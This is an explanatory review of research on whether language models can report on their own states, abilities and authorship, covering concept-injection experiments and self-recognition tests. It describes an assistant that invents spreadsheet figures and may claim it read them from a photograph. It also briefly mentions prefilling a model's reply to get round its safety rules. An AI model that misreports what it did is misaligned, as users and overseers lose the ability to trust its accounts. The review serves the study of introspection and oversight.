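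A possible reason is that an agent reviewing its work reads its own argument that the work is correct. Asking the agent to look for bugs produced the best-calibrated estimates. A user can try the same approach by asking "Which of these figures don't match the photograph?" instead of "Did you read the table correctly?"

Some researchers and companies ask models to rate their internal states with a number. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tested such ratings in eight models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. Each model held 100 conversations and rated, from 0 to 9, how happy, interested, focused and impulsive it was. The researchers compared these ratings with probes, which are measurements calculated from a model's internal values. A focus probe, for example, measures how closely those values resemble the ones that appear when the model follows an instruction to be focused.

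The ratings were only weakly related to the probe's score before the question. Even in the cases where the two were clearly related, that score explained only 2 per cent of the variation in the ratings. The score after the question explained 13.6 per cent. The question itself had changed the state that the probe measured. A question about the length of the previous reply changed the probes' scores just as much, so the effect wasn't due to asking about feelings.

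Even after the question, a rating was usually not specific to what it was supposed to measure. It was more closely related to its own probe than to any of the other three in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state. So if a model rated its focus as 8 last week and rates it as 4 today, the user learns very little about why its work got worse. The experiment concerned feelings rather than performance and used fairly small models, so it doesn't show that every numerical self-assessment is this poor.

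### "Did you write this?"

A user who asks a model about an earlier answer assumes that the model can tell whether it wrote that answer. Lindsey summarises earlier tests of this ability, which had mixed results. Panickssery and colleagues found that models had some ability to distinguish their own text from that of people and other models. Davidson and colleagues found no consistent ability, because models picked the answer they judged best. Laine and colleagues found that only some models did clearly better than chance.

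A model that identifies its own work by picking the best answer could respond wrongly to a complaint. Suppose the bookkeeper pastes a good spreadsheet and a bad one into a new chat and asks which one the assistant wrote. The model would claim the good one and attribute the bad one to something else, regardless of which it wrote.

*Know Thyself?* (2025) asked each of ten models whether it had written a given text. Each model had written only one text in ten, so always saying no would have been right 90 per cent of the time. Most models scored below that. They rarely said yes, and so missed nearly all of their own texts. When asked which of the ten models had written a text, they did about as well as random guessing.

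Easier versions of the task give better results. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) reports that in earlier work, the chat version of Llama 3 8B recognised its own text in several kinds of test, while the version without chat training did badly. *AwarenessBench* (2026) includes a test in which a model and a person each continue the same 128 characters, and the model has to identify its own continuation. But a model can succeed by recognising text that looks machine-made, whereas the bookkeeper's assistant would have to distinguish its own message from one written by an earlier version of the same product.

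Models react to their own text in a way that their answers may not show. In *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), models were more certain about what should come next after reading text they had written than after reading another model's text, even when the system prompt told all of them to write as a pirate. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote in one role and read in another, its certainty fell. Something about authorship therefore affects a model's calculations, but researchers measured this effect from the model's probabilities. Tests that relied on the model's words, which are all a user sees, gave much weaker results.

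### "Did you get that wrong?"

*Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes one method for training models to admit mistakes. The researchers prepared 385 school-level questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. In every training example, the assistant gave one of these answers and the user then asked whether it was true. The model learned to say yes after correct answers and no after incorrect ones.

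A model could do this well without any access to how it had produced an answer. The researchers had written the answers into the conversation in advance, so the model only had to check a statement against what it knew. This skill is useful, but someone else reading the answer could do the same check. If the mistake is a made-up total, supposedly read from a photograph that is no longer in the context, the model has nothing to check it against.

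OpenAI's trained version of GPT-5 had a harder task, which was to judge whether it had hallucinated. Its rate of correct admissions was 39.2 per cent, and its rate of false ones was 11 per cent. If both figures are shares of all its answers, about 22 per cent of its admissions were false. Such an admission would be a good reason to check the answer, but a developer who deleted every answer in which the model admitted hallucinating would lose some correct answers.

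Those two figures leave out the hallucinations that the model failed to admit. Users most need that rate when the model says "No, I read the figures from your photograph", because that reply will stop them from checking. Both training methods also use questions about a mistake in an answer that is still in the conversation. A model might learn to admit that it invented a spreadsheet and still be unable to explain correctly why it can't produce a real one on another day.

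### "Can you do this?"

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) is the most direct test of models' claims about their abilities. The researchers gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta 1,140 short programming tasks. Before attempting each task, a model estimated its probability of success. The researchers compared these estimates with the results of separate runs of the tasks.

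Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at giving higher estimates to tasks they went on to solve than to tasks they failed. This counts in favour of self-report, since a low estimate carried some information. Newer and larger models weren't generally better at telling the tasks apart, although Claude models improved from one generation to the next. Reasoning models had to give their estimates without reasoning, because otherwise they could have solved the task first.

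The researchers then offered models nine paid tasks in a row. A model earned a dollar for a success, lost a dollar for a failure, and could decline any task. Each task had an even chance of being one the model could solve. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures and was accepting only about half the tasks by the fifth offer, while GPT-4.1's acceptance rate barely changed. The models' decisions were consistent with their stated estimates, which suggests that the estimates were meaningful.

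Claude Sonnet 3.5 mostly became more cautious, without getting better at telling which tasks it could solve. The bookkeeper's assistant might do the same if Friday's chat already contained two failed attempts.

In a third experiment, ten models worked on longer programming tasks and updated their estimates after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were no better than the others. Some of the apparent overconfidence could come from faulty tests that reject correct solutions, but such tests can't easily explain why confidence rose during the work.

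Barkan and colleagues measured claims such as "I have an 80 per cent chance of solving this". The bookkeeper's assistant denied that it could read images at all, which was a different kind of mistake, if it was a mistake. A model can be overconfident about hard programming tasks and still deny a basic feature of the product it runs in. To test such denials fairly, researchers would need to switch features on or off, ask models whether they have them, and count both false denials and false claims.

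None of these experiments removed one of a model's abilities and then asked the model what had happened to that ability. Researchers could do this with any model that has published weights and accepts images. They could have the model convert a photographed table, then block images in half the conversations, change the system prompt in others and leave the rest alone. After the user sent a second photograph, the researchers would ask the model why its answer was different, or whether anything had changed. They would also give the same transcripts to a nearly identical model. If that model named the right cause just as often, the first model's explanation would have come from what was in the conversation.

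## Experiments that alter a model's internal state and ask it to report

Researchers who work only with a model's inputs and outputs can't tell whether a correct self-report reflects what happened inside the model or is just a good guess. Since 2025, several groups have addressed this problem by changing a model's internal state and then asking the model whether anything is different. These experiments provide the best evidence that language models can introspect, and also some good reasons to doubt it.

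### Adding a concept to a model's activations

A model processes each token in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Activations depend on the text, unlike the model's weights, which stay the same from one request to the next. Some patterns of activations correspond to particular concepts. To find the pattern for "bread", Lindsey gave Claude the prompt "Tell me about bread", recorded the activations just before the reply, and subtracted the average activations for 100 other words.

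He then added this pattern to the model's activations while it was working on something else:

new activations = old activations + strength × concept pattern

This is called concept injection. The text stays exactly the same, so the model can't find out about the injection by reading the prompt.

In his first test, Lindsey told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half the trials. He then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. To succeed, the model had to name the thought correctly and report detecting it before or while naming it. At the best injection strength and layer (about two thirds of the way through the model), Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, Anthropic's released models never claimed to detect a thought.

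An injection might make a model more likely to answer yes to any question. To test this, Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking questions such as "Do penguins live at the North Pole?", and Opus 4.1 did not say yes more often.

But users don't explain an experiment before they ask a question. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 said yes 20 per cent of the time with no injection and 42 per cent with one. Only 2 of 50 replies showed any sign that the model had recognised the injected concept. A user who asks an assistant whether something feels different today is asking much the same question, and might get a yes when nothing has changed.

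### Four criteria for introspection

Lindsey counts a model's description of its internal state as introspective if it meets four criteria:

1. Accuracy: the description is correct.
2. Grounding: the description depends causally on the state it describes, so a different state would have produced a different description.
3. Internality: this influence runs inside the model, without passing through text that the model has already written.
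4. Metacognitive representation: the model registers a fact about its own state before putting it into words.

One failed trial shows why the internality criterion matters. When "amphitheaters" was injected in a late layer, the model first denied detecting anything. It then described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", noticed the odd word and changed its answer to yes. The final answer was correct and depended on the injection, but the model inferred it from its own sentence, as any reader could have. Claude's counts from Vanik's session logs were useful, but they fail this criterion too.

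The fourth criterion excludes answers that a model could give without representing the fact that it has a particular thought. For example, if researchers stimulate the pattern for "love" and ask the model what it is thinking about, it may start with "I am thinking about", as most answers would, and then add "love" because the injection has made that the most likely next word. Lindsey instead asked a yes-or-no question about whether there was an unexpected thought, because answering it requires an extra step. He says he has no direct evidence that his models meet this criterion.

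### Did you mean to say that?

Another of Lindsey's tests is closer to what users ask, because it concerns an answer already in the conversation. Lindsey gave the model a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and asked what word came to mind. He then filled in the model's answer himself, as developers can, with an unrelated word, such as "bread". In the next turn he asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?"

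The models usually said the word was an accident, which was correct because they hadn't chosen it. They could have inferred this from the conversation, in which "bread" was an unlikely reply, or from their activations just before the reply, which already encoded a prediction of what they would say.

Lindsey repeated the test and added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activations while it processed the sentence about the painting. Opus 4.1 disowned the planted word less often and more often said it had intended the word. The visible conversation was the same in both versions, so the difference must have come from the activations.

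Lindsey tested 50 pairs, each made up of a sentence and a planted word, and ruled out several simpler explanations. Injecting an unrelated concept didn't have the same effect, so the model wasn't just reacting to interference. Injecting the right concept later, during the question about whether the model had meant the word, didn't work either. He also checked whether the model could still copy out the original sentence, in case the injection had overwritten what it read.

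The effect was largest in Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, the most capable of the nine released models Lindsey tested. Many of the others showed a smaller effect. For each model, Lindsey reports results at the layer and strength that worked best, which makes the effect look somewhat larger than it would at a setting chosen in advance. The best layer in Opus 4.1 was just over halfway through the model. The layer that worked best for detecting injected thoughts had no effect here, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms.

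This is evidence of internal access, because the model's answer about its earlier reply depended on something that a reader of the transcript couldn't see. But the model was also easily misled. After the injection, it claimed as its own a word that Lindsey had put there, and in the same reply it invented a reason why the word had come to mind. In one case the reason was so strange that the model withdrew it, but in another it sounded plausible and the model stood by it.

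Lindsey suggests that the model may check whether the word fits its earlier activations. This could help it recognise words that someone else has inserted into its response, which people often do to get round a model's safety rules. The check tests whether the word is the kind of thing the model was about to write, but contains no record of who wrote it or why. If the bookkeeper asked the assistant whether it had meant to write a certain total, the check could flag a very odd figure, but a plausible invented figure would pass because the model was likely to write something like it.

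### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

In Lindsey's first test, a successful model both detected the injection and named the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) measured detection and naming separately in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. They ran the test on two very large models with published weights, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using 821 concepts. The table gives each model's highest rate in any layer, counting only replies that made sense.

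| | Detected an injection | Also named the right concept |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% |

Neither model reported detecting anything in trials without an injection, but there were only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. A model with a false-alarm rate of 9 per cent would still produce no false alarms in 30 trials about 6 per cent of the time.

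The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concept. Of the 4,733 times Qwen named a specific wrong concept, it said "apple" 3,542 times (about 75 per cent). "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer. If the models had partial information about the concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it, such as "cake" or "flour" when the concept was bread. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess a common, concrete word.

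They also found that detecting an injection and naming the injected concept are affected by different things. They replaced the model's "Ok" at the start of the conversation with the name of the concept they were about to inject. This raised Qwen's rate of correct naming from 6.1 to 23.8 per cent in one layer, but did not raise its detection rate by more than 11.4 percentage points in any layer. Qwen also named the concept much less often if the injection stopped before it began to reply, which suggests that many correct answers came from the injection making Qwen more likely to write the word.

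The same problem may arise when users ask an assistant about a lost ability. Even if the assistant can detect that its processing is unusual, it may give "a recent update" as the cause by default, just as Qwen defaults to "apple". Nobody has tested this, but if it happens, the assistant's explanation would give the wrong cause for a real problem.

The detection rates should be read with some caution because, in many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say so about itself. Lederman and Mahowald concentrated on layers where the rates differed. Even at one of those settings, an injection led Qwen to report feeling as though it had hands 29 per cent of the time, and to agree that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow 16.3 per cent of the time. Because Qwen claimed injected thoughts of its own more often than it made either of these claims,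 Lederman and Mahowald consider the effect real at these settings.

*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports a more serious problem in small models, where an injection makes the model more likely to answer "yes" to almost any question. The model may then seem to detect the injection when it is only showing this bias towards "yes", which is the correct answer. Morris and Plunkett call this kind of shortcut causal bypassing. By the four criteria, the model's report is accurate and depends on the injection, but the model doesn't represent anything about its own state.

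### Does detecting an anomaly count?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel's objection in *Can LLMs Introspect?* goes further. Their finding that simple classifiers match the models applies to two other kinds of experiment, not to Lindsey's. In one, Ji-An and colleagues calculated a label for each sentence from the model's own activations and asked the model to predict the labels of new sentences. Singh's team found that a classifier could predict the labels equally well from the words alone, before the model had processed them. When the team broke the link between the labels and the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than it would have by always picking the more common label.

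The second experiment, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, tested whether a model could tell how strongly it held to a fact when the prompt contradicted it, for example by saying that Rome is the capital of France. For Google's Gemma, a classifier given only the words "France" and "Rome" was right 57 per cent of the time, while the model itself was right 48 per cent of the time. Since the classifier had no access to the conflict inside the model, the original result didn't demonstrate introspection.

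Concept injection avoids this problem because the text contains no trace of the injection. Singh's team instead asked what the models were detecting. They added a third kind of trial, called "gaslight", in which they left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B detected injections fairly well, with very few false alarms on ordinary trials, but they often classified the gaslight trials as injections too. When the researchers added a separate answer option for manipulation through the text, Llama still did little better than chance and mostly chose injection, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The team couldn't run the test on the version of Claude that Lindsey used.

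A user who insists that an update broke the model may lead it to report an internal change, even if none occurred.

The two sides also disagree about what introspection is. For Singh and colleagues, a model must represent its own states as states, not just react to them. They give the example of a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an internal number passes a threshold. Its reports would be accurate and would depend on its internal state, but few people would call this introspection. Singh and colleagues accept that a real introspector might notice a thought and be wrong about its source, so the gaslight trials don't prove that models can't introspect.

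Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) reply in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* that detecting an anomaly can itself be introspection. They use Lindsey's criteria, which an anomaly report can meet if it depends on an internal change and isn't just that change turned directly into a word. Some models introspect a little by this definition, but nobody has shown that any do by Singh's. Users don't need to settle the dispute, because under either definition the model's report doesn't reliably distinguish an internal change from a suggestive prompt.

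### When the information stays inside

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found no ability in models to detect changes to their own computation. He tested eight models with published weights and between 0.5 billion and 15 billion parameters. He altered one part of a model's computation while it worked on a standard benchmark question, then asked it whether anything had changed. He paired these runs with sham runs in which he altered nothing, so a model that always said yes would do no better than chance.

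Over 11,216 pairs, the models' reports had an AUC of about 0.5007, where 0.5 is random guessing. Ferrara also calculated that any effect hidden in his data would be less than 0.0015 above chance.

The information was nevertheless available inside the models, so they failed at some point between holding it and putting it into words. In the two models he checked, a simple classifier that read the activations could tell altered runs from sham runs 95.8 per cent of the time in one and 75.0 per cent in the other. A model that he trained to report such changes correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs in a test with new alterations.

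Qwen2.5-7B gave the same yes-or-no answer in every trial that Ferrara could score, but it tended to be less confident in that answer after an alteration. Given one altered run and one sham run chosen at random, picking the one with the lower confidence rating would identify the altered run about 65 per cent of the time. A user couldn't tell from the answers alone whether the model had been altered, and a single confidence rating wouldn't help much.

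*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) found a similar gap with an injected "pain" state. The state changed the model's behaviour, and researchers could read it from the activations at the point where the answer formed. But the model didn't report it more often than in matched controls, except in one case where the difference was 2.2 percentage points. The data are in Ferrara's online repository, so this may not be an independent confirmation.

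Model size may not explain the difference. Lederman and Mahowald used far larger models than Ferrara did, but Zou and colleagues got positive results from three small ones, using a task that avoided yes-or-no questions. The prompt lists ten words with labels. The researchers inject a concept at one of them or do nothing, and the model has to answer with a label or "none". Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10 per cent of the time. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) describes an earlier task by Hahami and colleagues that also avoided yes-or-no questions, in which a model has to say which of several sentences an injection affected.

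| | Named the right position after an injection | Answered "none" without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

These figures are close to the best the models can do, because the team tuned the layer and strength for accuracy and kept the 300 concepts that the models located best. Performance also depended heavily on the labels. When the team numbered the ten words in a shuffled order, Llama correctly answered "none" in only 13.3 per cent of trials without an injection, and reported a change that hadn't happened in the rest. The studies suggest that small models can report some internal changes under favourable conditions, but can lose this ability when the question changes slightly.

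### How a report forms inside the model

Published weights let researchers trace the steps between an injection and the model's answer by studying attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Zou and colleagues found that 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers affect whether the model reports a change at all, and that one or two "router heads" in a later layer affect which position it names.

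To test this, the researchers ran the model with an injection but replaced the gate heads' output with the output from a run without an injection. The model then answered "none" more often, even when the router heads still had the position information. They also made the router heads attend to the wrong word, and the model most often named that word, although the effect was weaker in Gemma. A model can therefore fail to report an injection even when it contains the information, or report the wrong position because one component attended to it.

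*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a similar two-stage process in Google's Gemma 3 27B. Some features of the activations respond to many kinds of injection, and other features further on in the model promote the answer "no" by default. An injection that activates enough of the first group suppresses the second, and the model says it has detected something. Identifying the concept relies mostly on different mechanisms from detecting the injection, in later layers, which agrees with Lederman and Mahowald's finding that models can do one without the other.

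The ability seems to come from the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Before that training, Gemma claimed to detect a thought about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not there was one. The same study also tested OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers have published versions from each stage of training. After learning to imitate example answers, the model still gave many false alarms. After learning from pairs of better and worse answers, it gave almost no false alarms and still made some correct detections.

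But assistant training also teaches models to deny having thoughts or internal states. When the researchers removed the activation pattern associated with refusing requests, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. Lederman and Mahowald saw something similar in trials where their models answered no. In the middle layers, the ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as without an injection, but the last layers lowered it.

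An assistant's statement that it notices nothing unusual is very weak evidence. If there is a 50 per cent chance of an injection, and Gemma detects 10.8 per cent of injections with no false alarms, a "no" lowers that chance only to 47 per cent. With the refusal pattern removed, a "no" would lower it to 28 per cent and a "yes" would raise it to about 90 per cent.

Better training could therefore make self-reports more useful. Ferrara's trained model is one example, though it learned to report only the kind of change it had practised on. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) warns that trained reports may rely on signals that merely accompany the injection. The study injects concepts into models that accept images and tests whether they mistake the injected content for something they saw. The bookkeeper has a very similar question, which is whether Monday's figures came from the photograph.

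### Behaviour can change before the self-description does

Unlike concept injection, further training is a common way for companies to update a model in a product. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) examined how such training affects self-report. They invented 100 characters with hidden preferences and trained Qwen3-32B to choose on the characters' behalf. Gregor Samsa, for instance, might care a lot about how noisy a washing machine is and less about its price. Each character weighed five such features, and the weights were random, so the model couldn't have guessed them from common sense.

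The training showed the model only which option each character would choose. In separate conversations, the researchers asked it how heavily it weighed each feature. They then compared its answers with the weights they had worked out from its choices.

In an early version saved during training, the model's choices already followed the characters' preferences well, with a correlation of 0.82, but its description of how it chose matched its choices at only 0.25. In a later version, the correlation between choices and preferences had risen modestly to 0.92, while the match between description and choices had risen to 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to describe itself.

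Atkinson and colleagues found that the information about preferences had moved to earlier layers. They suspect that the parts of the model that put such information into words can use it only if it is available in early enough layers. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in the smaller Qwen3-14B, it described its preferences much more accurately than when they trained all of them.

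The researchers also looked for a way to detect honest self-reports without checking the answers. In 32 pairs of models, they measured how far each model used the same trained components to make choices and to describe them. The similarity averaged 0.34 in the models with accurate descriptions and 0.08 in the others. The two groups' scores overlapped, so the measure can't yet be used to determine whether a particular model's report is honest.

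A recently updated model could therefore behave in a new way but still describe its old behavior, or no particular behavior. This might explain some false denials of ability. However, the experiment dealt with simple preferences, and the delay didn't appear in Google's Gemma 4 31B. When the researchers let Qwen reason before answering, its descriptions stayed fairly accurate throughout training.

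The accurate descriptions also concerned only the model's current preferences, and the researchers didn't ask whether those had changed.

### Why detecting an injection differs from noticing an update

An injection creates a conflict within a single computation. The text about a crooked painting produces certain activations, and the researcher adds a pattern that doesn't fit them. Later layers can detect the mismatch because they process both the context and the altered activations, and their weights determine what is normal for that context.

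Let f(c, w) be the activations that weights w produce from context c. An injection changes them to f(c, w) + αv, where v is the concept pattern and α its strength. The later layers still use w, so the added αv can stand out as unusual. A weight update replaces w with w′ throughout the model, so the activations become f(c, w′) and the later layers that might detect a change also use w′. There need not be any mismatch between the two, however much the activations differ from those before the update.

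The comparison isn't perfect. A small or careless update might leave parts of a model poorly matched to each other, which the model might detect as an anomaly. A provider could also steer a product by adding patterns to its activations, as these researchers did. In either case, the model might detect that its present state is unusual, but not when the change began.

Changes to settings can leave even less to detect. Software applies top_p after the model's last layer, so lowering top_p doesn't alter any activation until a different token enters the context. If the router sends Friday's request to another model, that model's activations are normal for it.

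The planted-word experiment suggests what could happen if the bookkeeper asked an updated assistant whether it had meant to produce Monday's spreadsheet. The new weights would process Monday's conversation from scratch, and the assistant might compare the spreadsheet with what it would now be likely to write. If the new version tends to refuse such requests, it could say it hadn't meant to produce the spreadsheet, even though the old version produced it normally. If it still tends to fill in plausible expenses, it could say the invented figures came from its own careful reading of the photograph.
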